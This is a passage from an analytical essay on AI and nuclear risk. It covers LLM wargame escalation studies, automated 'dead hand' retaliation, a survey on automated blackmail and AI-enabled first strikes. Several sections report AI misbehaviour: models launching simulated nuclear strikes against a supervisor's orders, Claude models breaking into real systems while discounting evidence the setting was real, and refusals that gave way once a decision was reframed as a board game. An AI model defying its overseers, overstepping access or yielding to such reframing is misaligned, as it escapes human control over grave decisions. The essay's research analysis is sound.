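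OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have since released newer models than those studied, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The flaws in the experiments' designs may stay relevant longer than the results.

### Why the results differ so much

The same model almost never uses nuclear weapons in one study but uses them in most games in another. The studies rewarded different things and counted nuclear use in different units.

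| Study | What the design rewarded | Nuclear choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivera and colleagues | Nothing directly, though each nation had goals | 0% to 0.2% of actions, or about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | Acting more forcefully than the opponent | Use in 81% to 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers, use in under 2% |
| Touchent | Launching, which always won | Launch in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model and situation |

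The units alone explain part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Nuclear weapons would be used in 81% to 95% of games if the chance per decision were about 5% to 9%. That is still several times the benchmark's rate, but the two studies are much closer than "under 2%" and "95%" suggest. The same arithmetic applies to people. In the cyber-weapon games run by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, at most 21% of human cabinets used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. But those cabinets faced only two crises, and their rules didn't reward escalation with territory.

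Designers can also produce peaceful results. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes 60 replays of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which a language model proposed moves and rated the outcomes, and an algorithm worked backwards to find each side's best choice. Of the resulting paths, 93% ended in de-escalation. The model had almost certainly read how the real crisis ended, so this is weak evidence of how peaceful it would be in a new one. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which human NATO players faced an AI-run Russian team. The designers wrote Russian priorities and limits on escalation into the model's instructions.

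### Do the models escalate because of what they have read?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that people draw the wrong lessons from these experiments. Wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models provides data about the models and very little about how a war between human-led states would go. They are right, and nobody should cite Payne's tournament as a forecast of war. The objection is weaker if the question is how an AI system would behave as an adviser or agent, because then the model itself is the subject of study. It is still doubtful, though, whether a model would act in a real job as it does in a game.

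They also suggest that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed. A model trained on these texts and statements would learn to threaten. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar two years earlier and said it needed testing.

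Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-4-Base, which had learned from the training text but had not later been trained to show restraint, was by far the most violent model in its study. The benchmark's pattern of frequent threats and very rare use looks a lot like what governments say in public. The effect of using Japanese also fits if, as Touchent suspects, Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims.

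Other results don't fit so well. The eight models in the benchmark were presumably trained on many of the same classics, yet GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it kept losing to Claude. Solopova and colleagues found that models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, even as those choices became more severe. So the models already produce plenty of peaceful language, and the difficulty is getting it to affect their choices.

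The training text is therefore probably one of several causes, along with later training and the rules of each game. A decisive experiment would train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the strategic classics. Later training may even reduce escalation. Panda and Reddie say Payne's paper links training on human ratings to escalation, but Payne suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained until the pressure became too great.

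### A bad habit or a disobedient machine?

Most of the studies can't show whether the models were ignoring what their commanders wanted, which is the important question for aligned AI. Nobody told the models how much nuclear risk their government would accept, so the studies measured what a model does by default when its orders leave the choice open.

Touchent's experiment shows how hard it can be to tell obedience from disobedience. In the prompt, the leadership expected its adviser to win, so a model that launched was following orders. Claude, reasoning in Japanese, declined because it saw no reason to accept the "moral cost". Its refusal looks more like the act of a system with its own moral limits than of an obedient one, but it may have served the leaders' real intention better, since few governments that ask for victory want their adviser to destroy a country they have already beaten.

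Lamparth and colleagues came closer to testing obedience. They ran their simulation with and without the president's three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often when the priorities were included. It may have ignored the instruction to avoid escalation, or it may have followed the president's ranking and put American lives first.

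There is some evidence that models disobey orders outright. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2025 study of 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in which models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning didn't prevent this, and no aligned system would do it. The models' unstable answers on the benchmark also count against them, because a general who receives a nuclear threat only the second time he asks the same question doesn't have a system that reliably does what he intends.

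Default tendencies, by contrast, can be easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) gave a small model with little safety training the neutral scenario from Rivera's experiment. Asking the model to think about de-escalation strategies before each move cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, cut the score by 48%.

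A third change, adding a summary of about 50 words of research on how escalation happens, reduced the score by only 8%. Telling the model what to consider worked much better than giving it this background knowledge. This is only weak evidence about Panda and Reddie's proposal that strategists should write more about restraint for future models to learn from, because reading one paragraph is different from training on many texts.

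Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. That conclusion is too strong, because they did only ten runs per condition with a single model, and escalation rose over the 14 days even with the best prompt. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, which matters because a commander might delete the calming sentence if it seemed to be making him lose the war.

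If a few words of instruction can halve escalation, other words could presumably increase it. An obedient system would then be about as cautious as whoever wrote its instructions, possibly a contractor working years before the crisis. Researchers could measure obedience by running the same crisis under several orders, such as "accept defeat rather than use nuclear weapons" and "retaliate only after a nuclear attack", and counting how often each model breaks them.

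### Do models know that a game is a game?

The models may have escalated because they could tell that nobody would die. If so, their escalation may not show that they are dangerous, just as killing millions in a computer game doesn't show that a person is. Touchent's study gives this argument some support. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and took part only after he presented the decision as a move in a board game.

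To encourage their models to treat the crisis as real, Rivera and colleagues told them that actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation. The models still escalated. This doesn't prove that they would escalate in a real crisis, because they may have treated a world of eight nations named after colours as fictional.

The defence has a more serious weakness, because a model that would launch in a game but refuse in reality is safe only if it correctly judges which one it is in. The Claude models in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment broke into real systems and discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real.

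Those incidents involved hacking, and the models had received false information about where they were. A government would have no reason to deceive its own nuclear adviser in this way, but an officer tired of the adviser's refusals might. Touchent's experiment shows that the officer could do so by describing the real crisis as a game.

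## Does automating a nuclear threat deter attack or aid blackmail?

The models in those simulations decided each turn whether to escalate. A government could instead give a machine a standing order to launch nuclear weapons if the enemy takes a particular action. It could then tell the enemy about the order to make it believe a threat it might otherwise dismiss.

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out is often suicidal. Once an attack has destroyed a president's cities, firing back won't save them, and the attacker may respond with whatever it has left. The threat is even less believable when he is defending an ally, because his own cities are still standing and firing would put them at risk. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris" (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025).

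In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling suggested two ways around this problem. One is to give up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to. The other way is to raise the risk of a disaster that nobody chooses. A climber roped to a companion can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and drag both of them down.

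A machine that is sure to obey a standing order to launch nuclear weapons makes a government's threat more credible because the government can't back down. If the machine's sensors are imperfect, it also puts pressure on the opponent by creating a risk of accidental launch. A government could use such a machine to deter an attack or for blackmail, such as seizing a neighbour's territory and threatening anyone who interferes.

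### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system nicknamed "Dead Hand". The following sequence combines Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) and Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993).

1. When the leadership suspects an attack, it sends a preliminary command. This isn't a launch order, but it allows a reserve command post to issue one under certain conditions.
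2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring ground shocks, radiation and air pressure.
3. The post checks whether it can still reach the leadership and the General Staff. If it can, the decision stays with them.
4. If it can't, the power to launch passes to a small team in a bunker.
5. Once the post issues the order, special command rockets take off. For about 30 minutes they broadcast launch signals to the nuclear missiles below, bypassing the normal chain of command.

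The Soviet Union tested much of this chain on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket, which flew within range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed it. One of those missiles then launched towards a test area in Kamchatka.

The main dispute is about how much the people in the bunker decided. Blair, a former American missile officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. He wrote that the team only carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but not impossible. Podvig writes that the team's freedom to decide is unknown. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period after warning the enemy. The idea was very like Schelling's steering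 wheel, but it didn't get enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

Horowitz notes disagreement over whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but officials have revealed little else.

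The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system couldn't frighten an enemy. In a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two Soviet sources said it was meant to restrain their own side, because leaders who knew that revenge was certain could wait. One said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". If so, Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. It also required actual nuclear explosions, so a faulty satellite or radar alone couldn't set it off.

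### An American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new weapons, such as hypersonic cruise missiles that might arrive in six minutes, are leaving American presidents too little time to respond. An enemy might hope to kill the president or cut his communications before he could give an order, and an automated response would remove that hope.

Their second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), describes how the system might work. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons and authorise the best-fitting response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy, much as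 the Soviet officials had proposed. Wherever the system used AI, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree, and a person would step in if they didn't.

In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described the original proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther and McGiffin later said their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide. Both descriptions are partly right, because the president would choose the response but the software would judge whether there was an attack.

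That would make the American system more dangerous than Perimeter. It would react to incoming weapons rather than explosions, so a false alarm could set it off. Requiring the algorithms to agree would reduce that risk, but by less if one fault could affect them all, as with paired sensors.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue". Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that AI will greatly help early warning but that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He is less strict about later decisions, because "all bets are off" once nuclear weapons have been launched.

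Lowther and McGiffin also considered a safer alternative, building forces that can absorb a first strike and retaliate later. They objected that this would mean accepting many American deaths. But a dead hand wouldn't stop the incoming missiles either. It would mainly make retaliation faster and more certain, and American submarines can already retaliate later. A state less confident that its forces would survive a first strike has more to gain from a dead hand. This fits the claim in ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't.

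The proposal's manual mode is better than its automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might have less than ten minutes to make a decision he had never practised. Planning and rehearsing responses would help, and neither requires an automatic mode.

### Blackmail over Estonia

A dead hand that answers only a nuclear attack is defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that an invader could use the same technology. Nuclear blackmail seems to have a poor record. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear threats are useful for anything beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sceptics count this as a failed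 attempt at nuclear blackmail.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested whether automation might make nuclear blackmail work better. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public pledge to keep humans in control.

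Each member of the public read one version, chosen at random, while the members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from those about the human-controlled one.

| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believed chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39% in both) |
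| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Believed chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28% against 26%) |

The automated threat had some effect in every survey, but the effect varied. The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because they thought the automated threat was no more likely to lead to nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can reason with, and so chose to be careful. The MPs may also have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving in to an unprecedented threat.

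Another possibility is that the effect on MPs is smaller than it looks, since nine percentage points is only about ten people. The preprint also reports their support on a seven-point scale and includes a vaguer threat that didn't mention nuclear use. Making the threat explicit shifted the MPs' average answer by 0.39 points on that scale, and automating it added only 0.18. By this measure, Putin could get about two-thirds of the effect just by making the threat explicit. But automation accounts for about 9 of the 13 percentage points if one counts only whether MPs supported defiance. With so few MPs, it's hard to say which measure is more reliable.

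The survey experiments are good evidence that automation can make an otherwise similar threat more frightening, because the researchers controlled what participants read. They are much weaker evidence of how often a government would yield, because participants had nothing at stake and couldn't consult allies or make a counter-threat. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on, whereas in a real crisis a leader would have strong reason to claim he had given up control while secretly keeping an override. The experiments also can't show whether any leader would dare to switch on such a system.

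### How much would automation add?

In a simple model, a target yields to a threat if

*p* × *L* > *S*

where *p* is the chance it sees of punishment if it defies the threat, *L* is the loss it would then suffer, and *S* is the value of what it would give up by yielding. If the loss is 1,000 times the stake, any *p* above 0.1% is enough.

Automation adds very little to deterrence on these numbers. An attacker that sees even a 5% chance that the other side's submarines will retaliate already faces 50 times the risk needed to deter it, so raising that chance to 99% makes no difference to its decision.

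But the loss isn't always so large compared with the stake. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39% on average, and many still supported defying Putin. An MP who shared that estimate and followed the model must have valued the stake at more than 39% of the loss. This is conceivable because Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon, not necessarily to start an all-out war, while giving in could break up NATO and invite further demands. When the stake and the loss are this close, raising *p* from 39% to 50% could change the decision. Automation may therefore be more useful for limited threats like this one than for deterring an all-out attack.

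The model so far leaves out accidents. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each crisis that a sensor error sets off the machine. Over five crises, the chance of at least one false launch is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Whether automation is worth the risk of an accident depends on how likely a deliberate attack was without it. If automation cuts the chance of an attack in each crisis from 0.5% to zero but adds a 1% chance of an accident, it doubles the danger. With the same accident risk, it reduces the danger only if the chance of an attack was above 1%, which is most plausible for a state whose forces might not survive a first strike.

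Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might also encourage a target to back down. That works only if backing down makes an accident less likely. Strictly speaking, *p* should be the chance that the target is hit if it defies the threat minus the chance that it is hit if it yields. If Russia left its machine on while its troops dug in, yielding would not remove the 1% risk.

### When both sides automate

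If both sides have such machines, either machine can start a war by mistake. If each has the same 1% chance of a false launch per crisis, the chance of at least one false launch over five crises rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

A false launch would also be more likely to lead to a nuclear exchange. When only one side has automated, the other side's leaders can still decide that a missile was an accident and hold their fire. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion. If leaders held back half the time, the chance of an exchange over the five crises would be about 2.5%. With two automatic systems, nobody could hold back, so the chance would be the full 9.6%, almost four times as high.

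Systems built for blackmail might also have conflicting orders. Suppose Russia's system will launch a nuclear weapon if NATO aircraft attack Russian troops in Estonia, and NATO's system will order that attack as soon as the troops cross the border. Each side hopes its commitment will make the other yield, but that works only if the other side learns of it before making its own. If both sides switch on their systems the same night and Russia then invades, the systems will start a nuclear war even if both work perfectly. Two systems that respond only to nuclear attack don't have this problem, because with perfect sensors neither would fire first.

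Better alignment makes an automated threat more credible but doesn't improve the sensors that trigger it. Suppose the sensors detect 95% of real violations and falsely report one in 1% of crises without a violation. A machine that follows its standing order 80% of the time would launch after 76% of real violations and in 0.8% of crises without one. A perfectly obedient machine would raise those rates to 95% and 1%. Alignment wouldn't prevent launches triggered by false reports, but it would prevent launches that a machine starts against its orders, which may matter more than the small increase in mistaken launches.

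Alignment also makes blackmail harder. If Putin changed his mind as the NATO aircraft took off, an aligned system would hold fire, so NATO would have little reason to fear his threat. To make the threat binding, he would need a machine that followed his earlier order over his later wishes, and he would have to convince NATO that he had no override. Retaliation after a leader's death doesn't raise this problem, because a dead leader can't change his mind. Aligned AI therefore suits a defensive dead hand better than blackmail, but an enemy would struggle to tell which one it faced, since the same machine could carry out either order.

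## Could AI let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces first?

A dead hand appeals most to a government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike. AI could add to that doubt by helping an enemy find hidden missiles. If an attacker destroyed all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike, the country would have none left to retaliate with and might have to surrender.

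Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might enable a successful first strike in a March 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the links that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the victim fires back. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive AI, mainly because the attacker has to get almost everything right on its first attempt.

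### Why a 90% success rate isn't enough

Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on its roads. An attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each submarine. If these chances are independent, it sinks all eight with a probability of

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

If the attacker also has a 95% chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, about five survive on average, and it destroys all 100 only 0.6% of the time. Its chance of destroying every submarine and every launcher is about one in 400. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each target.

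However, the targets may share a weakness. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker has broken the navy's code and can find every submarine, and that otherwise it can find none. Each submarine is in as much danger as before, but the chance of losing all eight rises from 43% to 90%. A new sensor that works against a whole class of submarine would have the same effect. A shared weakness among the launchers could raise the chance of losing all of them from 0.6% to 95%.

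A shared failure can also ruin the attack. If one decoy fools the sensor everywhere, all eight submarines survive. All eight survive 10% of the time in the example with the code, but only once in 100 million attempts if their chances of survival are independent. The attacker therefore wants to know beforehand whether its method works. A navy can test a new sensor in peacetime by following submarines without attacking them, but it can't rehearse the whole attack.

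So AI that makes each search slightly better is much less dangerous than AI that makes one discovery exposing many weapons together.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. But modern submarines are very quiet, and the ocean distorts sound and is full of other noise. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) mentions a British and a French missile submarine that collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

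AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, from magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and from satellite radar that detects wakes on the surface. But even a perfect sensor would have trouble with a moving target. A searcher could find a stationary submarine by sweeping the ocean in strips, like someone mowing a lawn, whereas a moving one may wander into a strip already searched. If a full sweep takes time *T*, the usual formula for the chance of finding a moving submarine within time *t* is

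1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

Reaching 95% takes about three times as long as a sweep, and 99% takes more than four times as long. A 95% chance of finding all eight takes about five times as long as a sweep, and the searcher must keep track of the ones it has already found.

False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose software divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into squares of 100 square kilometres and wrongly reports a submarine in one square out of 10,000. Each sweep then produces 30 false contacts and at most eight real ones. Less sensitive software would report fewer false contacts but miss more submarines. Stefanick writes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI that is better at recognising engine noise would produce fewer false alarms, but it can't recover a signal that the water has destroyed.

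Underwater drones could follow a submarine once someone had found it. But they would have to match its speed for weeks, stay quiet and report its position, and sending those reports could reveal the drones. Stefanick thinks drone tracking is unlikely to work reliably within the next decade or two.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home in protected areas called bastions, where they can hunt intruders with ships, aircraft and seabed sensors. If the defender detects an intruder at three times the rate at which the intruder detects submarines, the defender will make the first detection three times out of four. Better AI could therefore protect submarines in these waters.

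China is working on such a network. Sullivan (2026) describes its Transparent Ocean plan as five layers of equipment, from seabed cables to satellites, including an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" that combines the data. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China had the ambition but not yet the capacity to challenge American submarines in this way.

Chinese researchers also built an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%, according to Militarnyi's *Submarine Survival Could Drop to 5%*. That figure came from a simulation. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* points out that the simulation assumed many linked sensors, which China could install mainly in waters it controls or in narrow passages. Even if the 5% chance applied everywhere, at least one of eight submarines would survive about a third of the time.

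Experts disagree about how detectable submarines will become in the open ocean. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that of the technologies under debate, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection, and only gradually. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* is sceptical that quantum radar will be a "submarine killer". But an article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar.

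The sceptics have the better case for now, but submarines haven't always been hard to find. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the Atlantic. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Soviet Union took years to adapt.

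In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, sensing would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one went to sea, sensing would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's working life.

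The paper presents this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. One possible cause it gives is that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away takes a sensor about a thousand times as sensitive. Faster research would also help designers of quieter submarines and decoys, although a navy can't easily rebuild submarines already in service.

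### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to finding these trucks in satellite images. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process, and China parades many of its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can get pictures to train software on.

The attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact location if it can strike the whole area where the launcher might be. A launcher driving at 60 km per hour can travel one kilometre for every minute it goes unseen. The table assumes the launcher can drive in any direction and that one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres.

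| Minutes unseen | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads needed per launcher | Warheads needed for 100 launchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13 km² | 1 | 100 |
| 12 | 452 km² | At least 16 | At least 1,600 |
| 30 | 2,827 km² | At least 100 | At least 10,000 |

Cutting the time a launcher goes unseen from 30 minutes to two reduces the task a hundredfold. AI could help by analysing images faster and by working out which roads a launcher is likely to take. But a missile from a submarine 2,000 km away takes about 12 minutes to arrive, so even an attacker with perfect tracking up to launch would still be in the middle row of the table, unless it could redirect warheads in flight. China couldn't fire 1,600 warheads, since it has only about 600, according to the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*.

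The defender also has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, move them under cloud or build dummy launchers. If it adds three convincing dummies for every real launcher, the attacker needs four times as many warheads. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites tracking its launchers, though that might look like the start of a nuclear war.

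An attacker knows where missile silos are, but they are so strong that a warhead has to land almost directly on top of one to destroy it. AI could improve guidance, but the defender might launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

All these calculations assume that the defender is on alert. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that an attack would be easiest in peacetime and without warning, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. If only two of the eight submarines are at sea, a 90% chance of sinking each gives an 81% chance of sinking both, and nearly all the other nuclear forces are stationary. A defender can prevent this by keeping more of its forces at sea and on the road, at considerable cost. The attacker's leader would also have to start a nuclear war when no crisis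 seemed to require one.

### The links that carry the orders

An attacker could instead leave the weapons intact and stop the order to fire them. Lalwani says American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and aircraft. Countries have buried some command bunkers about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Locating such a bunker more precisely wouldn't help an attacker much, so AI would most plausibly help with hacking.

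AI can find software flaws that people have missed, and it might also break codes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this a real danger to the systems that transmit launch orders. They are less worried about the weapons themselves, which are technically simple and aren't connected to a network that an enemy could hack.

Suppose a government has five separate links to its nuclear forces and a hacker has an 80% chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the hacker has a 33% chance of disabling all five. If all five run the same faulty software, that chance rises to 80%. Varying the software between links, and using older equipment with no software for some, is therefore a good defence against AI hacking. The defender can also use AI to find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them.

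Winter-Levy adds that an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and if the other side discovered the test, it might think an attack had started. The attacker could test the malware on a copy of the network, but the copy's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about a very secret system.

Cutting a government's communications with its nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and Russia's Perimeter system is designed to transmit launch orders if its leaders are killed. A cyberattack is more useful for delaying retaliation by an hour while the attacker hunts the remaining launchers. If an obedient AI were in charge of launching the weapons, a hacker who could forge its government's orders might get it to stand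 down.

### Shooting down the survivors

An attacker with good missile defences wouldn't have to destroy every enemy nuclear weapon in its first strike. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If five mobile launchers survived and fired one warhead each, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each warhead. It would stop all five about 99% of the time, provided the interceptors' failures were independent.

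If each missile also releases nine decoys that the defence can't distinguish from the warhead, there are 50 objects and only 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all five warheads falls below 3%. AI that could reliably pick out the real warheads would bring that chance back to 99%. But the defender's engineers would need data on enemy decoys to train such software, and rivals have strong reasons to hide their decoys or stage misleading tests.

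Larger attacks also defeat the defence. One Chinese Type 094 submarine carries 12 missiles. If each missile had a single warhead and no decoys, 44 interceptors would have only about an even chance of stopping all 12.

Interceptors in space could hit a rocket while it is still climbing, before it releases any decoys. But they orbit the Earth, so at any given moment most are too far from the launch site to reach the rocket in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000. At that ratio, the constellation could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster.

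That might be enough after a successful first strike, but an enemy with time to prepare could keep more missiles close together. It could also avoid the defence, for example with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

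### Would a large AI lead be enough?

Pimpale (2026) makes the strongest argument that these obstacles might be overcome, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as its rival. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the rival must spend ten times as much as the defender. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

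His own figures make a tenfold cut look hard. At the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration account for roughly 49% to 69% of spending. If AI made all of that free and changed nothing else, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3 million. Pimpale argues that the remaining costs also include a lot of office work, and that some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. So a tenfold reduction is possible, but only if AI also sharply cuts suppliers' costs.

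Timing matters as much as cost. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead would take two to five years to build what it needed. A rival would see thousands of launches and could respond with more missiles and decoys. Better software for analysing existing satellite data is more worrying because it could be almost invisible from outside. Winter-Levy says a rapid improvement of this kind might leave the rival vulnerable for a time without knowing it.

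| Source | Would AI defeat the second strike? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Probably not, though brief windows could open | The attack must be nearly perfect and nobody can test it |
| Edward Geist of RAND, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe his work | Not necessarily | AI also helps the defender deceive, and some search problems may be too hard for any computer |
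| Goldstein and Salib | Uncertain | The weapons are simple and hidden, but the command links might be vulnerable |
| Pimpale | Possibly, with a large lead | AI could make satellites and interceptors cheap |
| Pruet and colleagues | No prediction | Science might advance much faster than navies can replace submarines |

These positions differ mostly on how large the lead would be and how quickly the other side could respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, for example, argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry, but that Russia would be more vulnerable in the long run because it doesn't have one.

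People also disagree about what counts as a successful first strike. Many academics think destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is pointless, because the other 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who accepts this view might attack despite odds that Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider hopeless.

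Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. An aligned system shouldn't express that certainty, because it can't rule out convincing decoys. A president told that the system had probably found all the weapons would have more reason to hesitate. In the cyber-weapon games described earlier, every team that used nuclear weapons had a weapon it expected to prevent retaliation.

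### The danger of fearing a first strike

A government that fears a disarming strike may act on that fear even if the enemy can't carry one out. By the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, the decision to launch on warning depends on how the harm from failing to respond in time compares with the harm from a mistaken launch. If the government trusts its submarines to survive, it can retaliate later, so failing to respond in time does little harm. If that harm is a hundredth of the harm from a mistaken launch, the alarm must be more than 99% likely to be real to justify launching. If the government comes to believe that the enemy can find its submarines, it might consider the two harms equal, and the threshold falls to 50%. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, an alarm was 91% likely to be real, so the government would wait in the first case and launch in the second, even if the enemy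 couldn't actually find the submarines.

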